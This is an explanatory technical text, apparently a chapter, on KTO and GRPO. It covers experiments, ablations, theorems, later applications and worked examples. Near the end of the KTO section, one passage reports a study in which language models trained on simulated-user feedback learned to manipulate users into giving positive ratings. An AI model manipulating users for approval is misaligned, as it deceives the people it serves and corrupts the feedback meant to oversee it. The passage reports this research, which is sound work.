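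The classification shows that DPO and KTO have a similar form. Both compare a log-ratio with a reference point and pass the difference through a curve that flattens for gains. Whether this similarity explains DPO's success is an empirical question. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared DPO and a simplified offline version of PPO with two methods outside the class. The first two did at least as well at every model size, but the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Because the four methods also differ in many other ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the shared form, and Ethayarajh and colleagues say the benefit of belonging to the class is hard to determine.

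The classification also doesn't show that any of these losses matches human judgement. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms and say they don't mean that a simple loss function fully understands human behaviour. The students in the gambling experiment could see how much money they might win or lose, whereas a user who clicks thumbs-up can't see the answer's log-ratio. Ethayarajh and colleagues think people almost certainly value text differently from money, and they leave open which value function describes how people judge text.

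## Does KTO match methods trained on pairs?

Ethayarajh and colleagues expected a model to learn less from a good-or-bad label than from a preference pair, and hoped that the greater supply of labels would make up for it. To their surprise, KTO did about as well as DPO or better in their 2024 experiments, even when it was trained only on the same pairs, split into single records.

### The 2024 experiments

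The broadest comparison used four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion), trained on a mixture of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the example answers that supervised fine-tuning would have trained it to imitate.

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every model size. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO models that skipped fine-tuning produced rambling answers and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept answers at about their original length. On the two larger Llama models, KTO did about as well without fine-tuning as with it.

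The ties in models of up to 7 billion parameters are weak evidence, because preference training added almost nothing to supervised fine-tuning at those sizes. KTO's wins without fine-tuning are also less impressive than they look, because DPO was run without the fine-tuning that Rafailov and colleagues recommend for data like these.

KTO had a clearer lead on Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback with each method and with several altered versions of KTO:

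| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU | HumanEval | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
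| KTO, concave value function | 42.5 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 30.6 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, linear value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 57.3 | 28.8 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| KTO, no reference policy | 47.5 | 51.6 | 57.5 | 29.5 | 36.8 | 9.7 |

BIG-Bench Hard tests difficult reasoning, MMLU tests academic knowledge, HumanEval tests programming, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline model's.

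KTO's lead over DPO is large on GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and negligible on MMLU and HumanEval. On TydiQA, KTO scored 5 points below both DPO and the starting model. The version of the table in the paper's main text leaves out TydiQA and AlpacaEval 2.

The GSM8K scores are probably less precise than they appear. All of them, including those from runs with other values of β and the loss weights, are multiples of 0.5. That would be very unlikely on the full test set of 1,319 questions, but a sample of 200 would always produce it. On 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 13.5-point gap between KTO and DPO is hard to attribute to the choice of questions, but a 4-point gap could be chance.

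Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of conversations with ranked replies. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 65.2% of comparisons, and the DPO model's in 60.0%, but the difference is not significant. When they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%, GPT-4 still preferred the KTO model's answers in 63.1% of comparisons. They say this version outperforms DPO, but its 3-point lead is smaller than the margin of error on either score.

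Human judges gave KTO a wider lead. Workers at an annotation service compared each model's answers with the dataset's on 214 prompts, after skipping questions that needed specialist knowledge such as coding. They preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, a difference significant at the 5% level. The test covers one base model and one dataset, and its error bars don't include variation between training runs.

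The same test also shows how far to trust GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4 agreed with the workers on 68.7% of KTO's answers and 65.9% of DPO's, not far below the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers. But GPT-4 and the workers both usually favoured the trained model, so at these win rates their verdicts would agree about 57% of the time for KTO and 52% for DPO even if they were independent.

### Training with a tenth of the good examples

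To test whether KTO depends on having both responses from each pair, Ethayarajh and colleagues randomly discarded up to 90% of the preferred responses before training Llama-7B. This left ten dispreferred responses for every preferred one, most of them without a partner. They raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

This shows that KTO can train on badly unbalanced data, but DPO was a weak baseline at this size. KTO also benefited from a tuned weight, which DPO doesn't have. The value of 13.33 gives the 4:3 ratio that worked best on this mixture of data.

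Before introducing KTO, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests a cruder use of binary labels, a simplified offline version of PPO that gives every preferred response a reward of +1 and every rejected one −1. This method matched DPO on every model except Llama-30B, but it was unstable and sensitive to its settings, which is partly why the researchers looked for a better loss.

### Which parts of KTO's loss matter?

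The most informative row in the table is the one for KTO with a concave value function. This version replaces the loss on a desirable response, $\sigma(-u)$, with $-\log\sigma(u)$, and changes the loss on undesirable responses in the same way. The gradient weight on a response then stays large when the policy is badly wrong about it, as it does in DPO. This version's scores are within 1 point of DPO's on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they differ by 2.5 points. It was trained on the same split pairs as standard KTO, so splitting the pairs made little difference by itself. In this experiment, KTO's advantage seems to come from giving little weight to the responses that the policy is most wrong about.

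With a linear value function, the BIG-Bench Hard score collapses to 6.1 because nothing in the gradient keeps the policy near its starting point. The slope is constant, so every good response gets the same upward push and every bad one the same downward push throughout training. The reference point and the reference policy only add constants to the function, so neither affects the gradient. DPO without its weighting can degenerate for a similar reason. The AI judge's scores barely reflect the problem, since the linear version scores above DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

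Removing the reference point $z_0$ lowered the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, but only 0.4 on AlpacaEval 2. The GSM8K drop would be eight questions out of 200. The evidence that $z_0$ helps is therefore much weaker than the evidence for the shape of the curve. Jindal and colleagues found a larger effect in their diffusion model. In three settings, centring the scores on the batch average gave a win rate against the base model 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points higher than using no reference point. The benefit may not carry over to ordinary language models, whose log-ratios can be computed exactly.

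A version of KTO saves memory by dropping the reference policy and assuming it would make all responses equally likely. This version did better than DPO on most of the benchmarks, but only with a well-chosen weight $\lambda_D$. Changing $\lambda_D$ from 1.75 to 1.5 or 2.0 lowered scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard by several points.

Standard KTO is also sensitive to its weights. With $\lambda_D=0.5$ and $\lambda_U=1$, bad responses count twice as much as good ones, which is close to the median student's loss aversion in the gambling experiment. The BIG-Bench Hard score fell from 52.6 to 30.5 with these weights, and to 45.4 with $\lambda_D=1.33$, which is within the range that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 45.0, while lowering β to 0.01 made almost no difference to it.

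Some later runs qualify the claim that KTO doesn't need supervised fine-tuning. On Llama-3 8B, skipping that step raised the AlpacaEval score from 10.6 to 11.3 but lowered GSM8K from 60.2 to 57.9. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned, skipping further fine-tuning raised AlpacaEval from 13.0 to 16.6 but lowered BIG-Bench Hard from 32.4 to 20.4. The runs used different values of β, so the fine-tuning may not account for the whole difference.

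### Was the comparison fair?

Most runs used DPO's default learning rate, $5\times10^{-7}$, for every method. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO's best learning rate is usually 2 to 10 times DPO's, and they recommend starting KTO at $5\times10^{-6}$. If that advice applies to these runs, KTO was undertrained and its scores are too low. The rate may also have been poor for DPO, since it came from the original DPO paper rather than a search on these models and datasets.

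KTO probably made more updates than DPO. Every experiment used batches of 32, and in the paper's discussion of memory, a batch of $m$ means $m$ responses for KTO but $m$ pairs for DPO. If the experiments counted batches this way, KTO made twice as many updates in one pass over the same data, which would partly offset its low learning rate. The run with one response per prompt removes this advantage, because it has one record for each of DPO's pairs. That run still scored 50.0 on GSM8K, ten points above DPO, so extra updates can't explain most of the gap.

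Splitting pairs could bias the results in either direction. The rejected response in a pair may be good, and KTO would still penalise it. Jindal and colleagues compared the responses in two datasets with those of their base model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which indicates how often this might happen. The responses labelled bad won 47.3% of comparisons in kto-mix-14k, a set of split pairs, and 40.0% in UltraFeedback, so many of them were about as good as what the model already wrote. DPO needs only the ranking within each pair, so labels like these put KTO at a disadvantage.

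But split pairs are also cleaner than real feedback. Each prompt has one good and one bad response, so differences between prompts can't be confused with differences in quality. The labels also come from direct comparisons, so they don't depend on how strict or lenient each user is. Keeping only one response per prompt breaks up the pairs, but the labels still come from comparisons. The 2024 results may therefore understate KTO's strength against DPO on pairs and overstate how well it would learn from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

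They also don't test the original argument for KTO, that its labels are cheap enough for a developer to collect many more of them and train a better model. To test that, a developer would have to spend the same budget on pairs for DPO and on single labels for KTO, then compare the resulting models.

### What the theorem on contradictory labels proves

Ethayarajh and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for KTO's success, which is that it copes better when people disagree. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and a fraction $p$ of labellers prefer A, with $p$ above one half. DPO's optimum satisfies

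$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}.$$

If the reference policy favours B strongly enough, B remains the more likely response even though most people prefer A. In the theorem, KTO's update instead raises A's probability relative to B's whenever the two loss weights are equal.

Take $p=0.6$ and a reference policy that gives A a probability of 0.1 and B 0.9. At $\beta=1$, the ratio of A's probability to B's at DPO's optimum is $1.5\times\frac19=0.17$, so A gets a probability of only 0.14. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $1.5^{10}\times\frac19=6.4$ and A gets 0.87. The two responses are equally likely at about $\beta=0.18$. With the usual setting of 0.1, the theorem's bad case arises only if the reference policy makes B at least 58 times as likely as A. That isn't rare for long responses, whose probabilities can differ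 by far more.

However, the theorem compares DPO's optimum with the direction of KTO's update. DPO's update also raises A relative to B when training starts from the reference policy, and even at $\beta=1$ its optimum raises A from 0.10 to 0.14. The increase is small because a large β keeps the policy near the reference, as regularisation is meant to do.

KTO looks less attractive over a long training run. With equal weights, its average gradient favours A at every value of the log-ratios, so the updates never reach a stopping point. With enough steps on these two responses alone, A's probability approaches 1, whether the labels split 51–49 or 60–40. This holds at any β and for any reference policy that gives both responses some probability. DPO has the corresponding problem only when the labels are unanimous. On contradictory labels, the majority response is therefore guaranteed to win under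 KTO, but without the limit that disagreement places on DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness.

A second theorem shows that adding the same amount to every response's reward leaves preferences unchanged but changes the values that KTO's curve assigns if $z_0$ stays fixed. For example, with $\beta=1$ and $z_0=1$, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 have values of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73. Adding 10 to each reward raises all three values above 0.999. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why KTO's lead was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

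The theorem depends on a fixed $z_0$, an assumption the current version of the paper states explicitly. If the reference point is instead the policy's average reward, as in the paper's definition of a human-aware loss, it also rises by 10 and the values don't change. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect human judges to favour KTO.

### Choosing between KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend DPO for clean pairs and KTO for good-or-bad labels, especially when one label is much more common. They think KTO did well on pairs in their experiments because public preference datasets combine the views of many people who disagree.

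That explanation is reasonable but untested, since none of the experiments measured how the ranking of the methods changes with the amount of noise in a dataset. A developer with clean pairs has some theoretical reason to choose DPO, but the results don't show how clean the pairs would need to be.

### Tests since 2025

Many later applications of KTO still get their labels from pairs. In *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, Jindal and colleagues trained a model with KTO that beat LLaDA-8B-Instruct in 65.9% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k and 62.3% on UltraFeedback, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Results were similar with a second judge. Accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% on GSM8K and fell from 78.0% to 77.3% on HellaSwag.

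These results show that KTO works in a diffusion model, but not whether it works as well as training on pairs. The closest comparison is LLaDA-1.5, which was trained on about 350,000 pairs with a variant of DPO and had win rates of 57.2% and 60.3% against the same base model. Its pairs came from a different mix of data, while the KTO models were trained and tested on prompts from the same datasets. Jindal and colleagues say the comparison is not like for like, but take it as a sign that KTO needs less data.

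*Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) uses KTO to make medical answers more soothing. The training set labels rewritten, gentler replies good and the original doctors' replies bad. A medically sound reply can therefore count as bad because a kinder version exists. With DPO, the model would learn only that the kinder version is better.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, test KTO on labels that don't come from split pairs. They asked Qwen3-8B factual questions with its step-by-step reasoning switched on and off, three times each. They labelled the reasoned response good if reasoning consistently turned a wrong answer into a right one, and bad if it consistently did the reverse. Filtering left 4,830 good records and 2,143 bad ones. They used plain KTO and supervised fine-tuning as baselines for their own method, which gives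 different weights to different steps of the reasoning.

| Accuracy (%) | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Open | 34.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 67.1 | 68.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, NQ-Open | 29.9 | 28.5 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 68.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, NQ-Open | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SciQ | 13.6 | 36.1 | 28.5 |

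NQ-Open contains general-knowledge questions and SciQ contains science questions. KTO slightly improved Qwen3-8B, the model that wrote the training responses, and slightly lowered the scores of the smaller Qwen3-4B. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise. The differences are clear on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which KTO improved a great deal and supervised fine-tuning improved more. A model that starts with much lower scores may gain most from imitating Qwen3-8B's responses, which supervised fine-tuning trains it to do directly. There is no DPO result because these data contain no pairs.

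Wang and colleagues also tested the weight on bad records in their own method, which keeps KTO's form. Raising it from 1.5 to 2.0 lowered NQ-Open accuracy from 37.3% to 31.7%, although both settings fall within Ethayarajh and colleagues' recommended range. A weight of 1.0, which is outside the range, gave 36.3%. Wang and colleagues think their method is more sensitive to bad records than plain KTO is, so the result is mainly a reason to check the range before relying on it.

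### Clicks from real users

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ToolRec*, trained a model with KTO on click logs from Xiaobu, a phone assistant made by OPPO with more than 150 million monthly users. The assistant suggests several things the user might ask next. A set of suggestions counts as good if the user clicks any of them and bad otherwise. Pairs would be impractical because the logs rarely show two sets of suggestions for the same situation.

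The raw labels are poor. Three-quarters of users click at most about 7% of the time, so a missing click often shows only that someone rarely clicks. Luo and colleagues therefore weight each record by the user's own click rate $c$:

$$w = 1 \mp \alpha\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{c-0.07}{s}\right),$$

with a minus sign for good records and a plus sign for bad ones. Here $s$ reflects how much click rates vary between users, and $\alpha$ limits the size of the adjustment. If $\alpha=0.5$ and a user's click rate is $s$ above 7%, a set that the user ignores has a weight of 1.38 and one that the user clicks has a weight of 0.62. For someone who rarely clicks, the weights go the other way. This partly corrects for strict and lenient users, which KTO's standard loss cannot do because it uses one weight per label. It doesn't correct another source of error, which is that one click also marks the ignored suggestions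 in the same set as good.

Luo and colleagues report that their system increased both click-through rate and total clicks in live tests against strong baselines. The system also adds a new tool-retrieval step and gives extra weight to suggestions that operate the phone, so we can't credit the gain to KTO alone. The work shows that a developer can use KTO on natural feedback at scale, after considerable work on the labels.

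Conversations, like clicks, can provide a natural signal. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a model that infers feedback from its conversations with people, without expert annotation, and reports that the model improved over long deployments. The task was designed for the study, so the result may not extend to open-ended chat.

Estimating user approval more accurately won't help if approval is the wrong target. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) applies KTO repeatedly to conversations between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and simulated users, keeping only conversations with especially positive or negative feedback. The trained models learned to manipulate users into giving positive feedback. The paper attributes this to the feedback and predicts that other training methods would produce the same behaviour, so replacing KTO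 with DPO would not fix it.

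## How does GRPO do without a learned value function?

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, whereas PPO uses a learned value function as the baseline. KTO makes a similar comparison, but with a rough estimate of what the policy would write on average.

### What the value function does in PPO

PPO receives one reward, at the end of a response, but has to make each token in the response more or less likely. If a reward model scores every response to some prompt between 10 and 12, training on the raw scores makes every response the policy samples more likely, and the policy learns only from the small differences between these large updates. After subtracting a baseline of 11, training makes below-average responses less likely. A baseline that doesn't depend on which token the policy chose leaves the average direction of the update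 unchanged and can make the update much less noisy.

PPO uses a different baseline for each token. Let $V_t$ be the value function's prediction of the final reward just before token $t$, and ignore the KL penalty for now. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, define a token's advantage as the change in value it brings about:

$$A_t = V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

with the actual reward in place of $V_{t+1}$ at the last token.

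Suppose a policy solves a maths problem a quarter of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The table shows one correct response step by step, with each step treated as a single token.

| Step | Value before | Value after | Change in value | Reward minus value before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.25 | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.75 |
| Finds the key substitution | 0.30 | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.70 |
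| Does the algebra | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.10 |
| States the answer | 0.90 | 1 (the reward) | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Crediting each step by the change in value gives most of the credit to the substitution, even if the response later fails. If a later algebra mistake cut the value from 0.90 to 0.10, that mistake would have an advantage of −0.80, and the substitution would keep its +0.60.

The last column relies less on the value function but also credits the restatement, which hardly mattered. PPO usually blends the two measures using Generalised Advantage Estimation (GAE):

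$$A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0} \lambda^k\,\big(V_{t+k+1} - V_{t+k}\big).$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the change in value, and $\lambda=1$ gives the final reward minus $V_t$. Most open-source PPO code uses $\lambda=0.95$ by default, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning models. The final reward then has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places before the end, so the advantages of early tokens depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions.

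### Why the value function is costly and hard to train

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to avoid two problems with the value function. The first is its size, which is typically similar to the policy's. The trainer must store its weights, gradients and optimiser state, and run it on every sampled response. A value function can be much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was for its largest policy. But for DeepSeek-R1, whose policy has 671 billion parameters, a value function of similar size would have been a second very large model to train.

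The value function's training signal is also a problem, because a reward model usually scores only the finished response. PPO trains the value function to minimise the squared error between its predictions and that final reward, so all 1,000 predictions along a 1,000-token response have the same target. The target doesn't show which parts of the response raised or lowered the reward, so this has to be learned from many responses.

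Long reasoning makes the prediction even harder. Guo and colleagues point out that a reasoning model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so a partial response may be a poor guide to the final answer. For example, a mistake at token 500 matters less if the model is likely to correct it at token 3,000.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested value networks on maths problems and found that the networks barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. An inaccurate value function can still be a useful baseline, but it can't assign credit to the right steps. *TPPO* (October 2026) tries to improve value functions instead of removing them, but still describes assigning credit to intermediate steps as a challenge when the reward comes only at the end.

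### Using the group as the baseline

GRPO replaces the value function with extra samples. One round works as follows:

1. Save a copy of the current policy as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt from it.
2. Score every response, giving rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward, $\bar r$, from each reward and divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $d$:

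$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{d}.$$

4. Give every token of response $i$ the same advantage, $A_i$.
5. Update the policy with PPO's clipped objective, once or several times, and start again.

The group's mean reward estimates the value at the start of the response. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a 50% success rate, the mean's standard error is 0.25 for a group of 4, 0.125 for 16 and 0.06 for 64. Larger groups give a steadier baseline, but the policy must generate more responses for each prompt.

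Without a learned value function, GRPO has no separate advantage for each token. *FIPO* (2026) describes the result as uniform credit, regardless of what each step contributed. In the failed response above, GRPO would penalise the useful substitution as heavily as the algebra mistake.

Such mistakes tend to average out. A token that improves the chance of success appears more often in successful responses than in failed ones, so over many samples its positive advantages outweigh its negative ones. Giving every token the final reward minus a fixed baseline produces the same average update as giving each token its exact advantage, but the update is noisier, and the noise grows with the number of irrelevant tokens in each response. GRPO also rescales the advantages, which changes the average update in ways that depend on the prompt.

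### A worked example

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a maths problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations from it are 0.5625 for the correct response and 0.0625 for each of the others, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The advantages are

$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433} = +1.73 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} = -0.58 \text{ (three times)}.$$

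These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of responses. The sample version divides by one less, giving a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5. Shao and colleagues do not specify which version to use. For a fixed group size, switching versions multiplies every advantage by the same factor, so it acts like a small change in the learning rate.

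| Correct responses out of four | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so a rare success or failure gets an advantage that is large in magnitude. If all four responses have the same length and open with the same sentence, their gradient contributions for that sentence cancel, and only the text after the point where they diverge changes the policy.

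### The full objective

With the prompt written as $x$ and token $t$ of response $i$ as $y_{i,t}$, GRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,k_{i,t}\Big).$$

Here $J_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, and $|y_i|$ is its length in tokens. The expectation is over prompts and over groups sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ measures how much the policy has changed since it wrote the token:

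$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}.$$

$y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_{i,t}$. The ratio is 1 at the first update after sampling and moves from 1 if the trainer makes more updates on the same responses.

Clipping limits how much that drift can raise the objective. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$ and the old policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the advantage is positive, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.12, and beyond that the gradient from this token's reward is zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient disappears once the probability falls below 0.08. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient when the policy has moved the wrong way, so a token with a positive advantage whose probability has fallen to 0.05 still gets pushed back up. Clipping doesn't strictly bound the change,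 because updates on other tokens can move this one's probability past the limit.

Shao and colleagues made only one update per batch of samples when training DeepSeekMath, so the ratios were 1 when they computed the gradient, and clipping had no effect. Apart from the KL term, each token's contribution to the gradient was proportional to its response's advantage.

The factor $1/|y_i|$ averages over the tokens of each response before the outer sum averages over the group, as *DAPO* (2025) points out. If the correct response in the worked example has 200 tokens and a wrong one has 100, each token gets a weight of $1.73/(4\times200)=0.0022$ in the correct response and $-0.58/(4\times100)=-0.0014$ in the wrong one. A token in a long response therefore counts for less than a token in a short response with the same advantage, a bias that later methods are designed to remove.

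### The KL penalty in the loss

PPO's KL penalty is part of the reward, so it also becomes part of the advantage. GRPO subtracts a separate term, $\beta k_{i,t}$, and leaves the advantage to the task reward alone. It estimates the KL divergence at each token from the probability of the sampled token:

$$k_{i,t} = c - \log c - 1, \qquad c = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}.$$

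Later papers such as *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) call this the k3 estimator. For tokens sampled from the policy, the average of $-\log c$ is the KL divergence. Adding $c-1$ leaves that average unchanged, because $c$ averages 1, and ensures that no single estimate is negative, because $\log c$ is never greater than $c-1$.

For example, suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The plain log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.41, and the k3 estimates are 0.19 and 0.09. Both pairs average 0.14, the true KL divergence, but the k3 estimates vary much less.

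An accurate estimate of the divergence doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. With $\rho=1$, the number that multiplies a token's log-probability gradient is

$$A_i + \beta\,(c-1),$$

before dividing by length and group size. At $\beta=0.04$, the penalty contributes −0.02 if the policy has doubled a token's probability and +0.04 if it has halved it. These are small beside an advantage of 1.73. The downward push can never exceed $\beta$, but the upward push has no limit. If the policy samples a token that it has made 100 times less likely than the reference policy does, the penalty contributes +3.96. Averaged over the policy's samples, this is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. The two divergences agree closely when the policies are similar but can differ greatly when they are far apart.

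Moving the penalty also changes how it depends on response length. PPO adds up the penalties over a response, which matches the KL divergence in the RLHF objective. If each token contributes 0.01, the total is 1 for a 100-token response and 100 for a 10,000-token response. GRPO averages over tokens, so both have a penalty of 0.01. Guo and colleagues argue that PPO's version may discourage long responses, which would be a drawback when training a model to reason at length.

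### Groups that give no signal

If the responses in a group are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, but implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes the result zero. The KL term still applies to these responses, but the reward contributes nothing to the gradient.

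For a prompt with success rate $p$, the chance of such a group is $p^G+(1-p)^G$:

| Success rate | $G=4$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 10% or 90% | 66% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% or 99% | 96% | 85% | 53% |

The most useful prompts are therefore those the policy solves only some of the time. As training makes the policy more reliable, more easy prompts stop contributing.

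A value function would help with some of these groups. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time and all four samples happen to be correct, an accurate value function predicts 0.90 at the start, which leaves a small positive advantage. But if the policy never solves the problem, the accurate prediction is zero, so PPO also has almost nothing to learn from.

Some later systems skip uninformative groups. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DAPO filters out prompts with no successful response. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes a trainer that collects only responses with non-zero advantages in a buffer and updates the policy once it has enough of them. These methods keep the batches full, but the trainer must still generate the discarded responses, and the policy still learns nothing from problems it cannot solve.

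Scores from a reward model are rarely exactly equal, so groups scored this way almost always produce a signal. That isn't always desirable, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even trivial score differences into full-sized advantages.

### Scoring individual steps

Shao and colleagues also tested a variant that restores some credit assignment within a response. In this variant, a process reward model scores each reasoning step instead of the whole response. GRPO normalises each step score by subtracting the mean of all step scores in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later steps in the response.

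Suppose two responses have two steps each, scored 1 and 1 in the first response and 1 and 0 in the second. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each good step has a normalised score of +0.58 and the bad one −1.73. In the first response, the tokens of step one get $0.58+0.58=1.15$ and those of step two get 0.58. In the second, the tokens of step one get $0.58-1.73=-1.15$ and those of step two get −1.73.

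The advantages now differ within each response, but the good first step of the second response still has a negative advantage because of what followed it. The sum also depends on the number of steps. Ten steps that each score +0.58 would give the opening tokens an advantage of 5.8, so the formula may favour splitting the same reasoning into more steps.

In experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, scoring each step worked better than giving each response a single score. But it requires a learned network to score partial solutions, which brings back some of the difficulty GRPO avoids by removing the value function.

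### DeepSeekMath

GRPO changes how the trainer computes the advantage, and the reward can come from any source. It is best known for training models on answers that a program can check, but Shao and colleagues trained the original DeepSeekMath model with a learned reward model, even though the training problems had known answers. They used those answers to label the reward model's training data.

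DeepSeekMath argues that group comparisons suit reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model also leaves undetermined any constant added to all the rewards for a prompt, and subtracting the group mean removes that constant.

Shao and colleagues started with DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, and trained it on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. They sampled 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long, with a batch size of 1,024, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta=0.04$.

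| Accuracy without tools (%) | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 82.9 | 88.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 46.8 | 51.7 |
| MGSM-zh (school maths in Chinese) | 73.2 | 79.6 |
| CMATH (Chinese school maths) | 84.6 | 88.8 |

These results date from early 2024, when GPT-4 scored 52.9% on MATH. Scores on the Chinese benchmarks improved even though the reinforcement learning used only English questions. Scores also rose on tests that let the model write and run Python programs, which it had not practised during reinforcement learning.

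GRPO improved results mostly by making the model's answers more consistent. Shao and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, then measured how often the most common answer was correct and how often at least one answer was correct. GRPO raised the first rate but not the second. They conclude that training made correct answers more likely without extending the range of problems the model could solve. One would expect this from reweighting responses the starting model can already write, but they think the choice of questions and the simple sampling method may also have limited the result.

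On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO also beat an online method that samples responses and then fine-tunes on the correct ones. That method reinforces every correct response equally and never penalises a wrong one. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of GRPO's advantages, because the online method checked the answers directly while GRPO used the reward model's graded scores.

### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

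Guo and colleagues used GRPO on a much larger scale. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first fine-tuning it on example solutions. For maths, the reward was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. For programming, they checked the code with a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning and its answer between the required tags.

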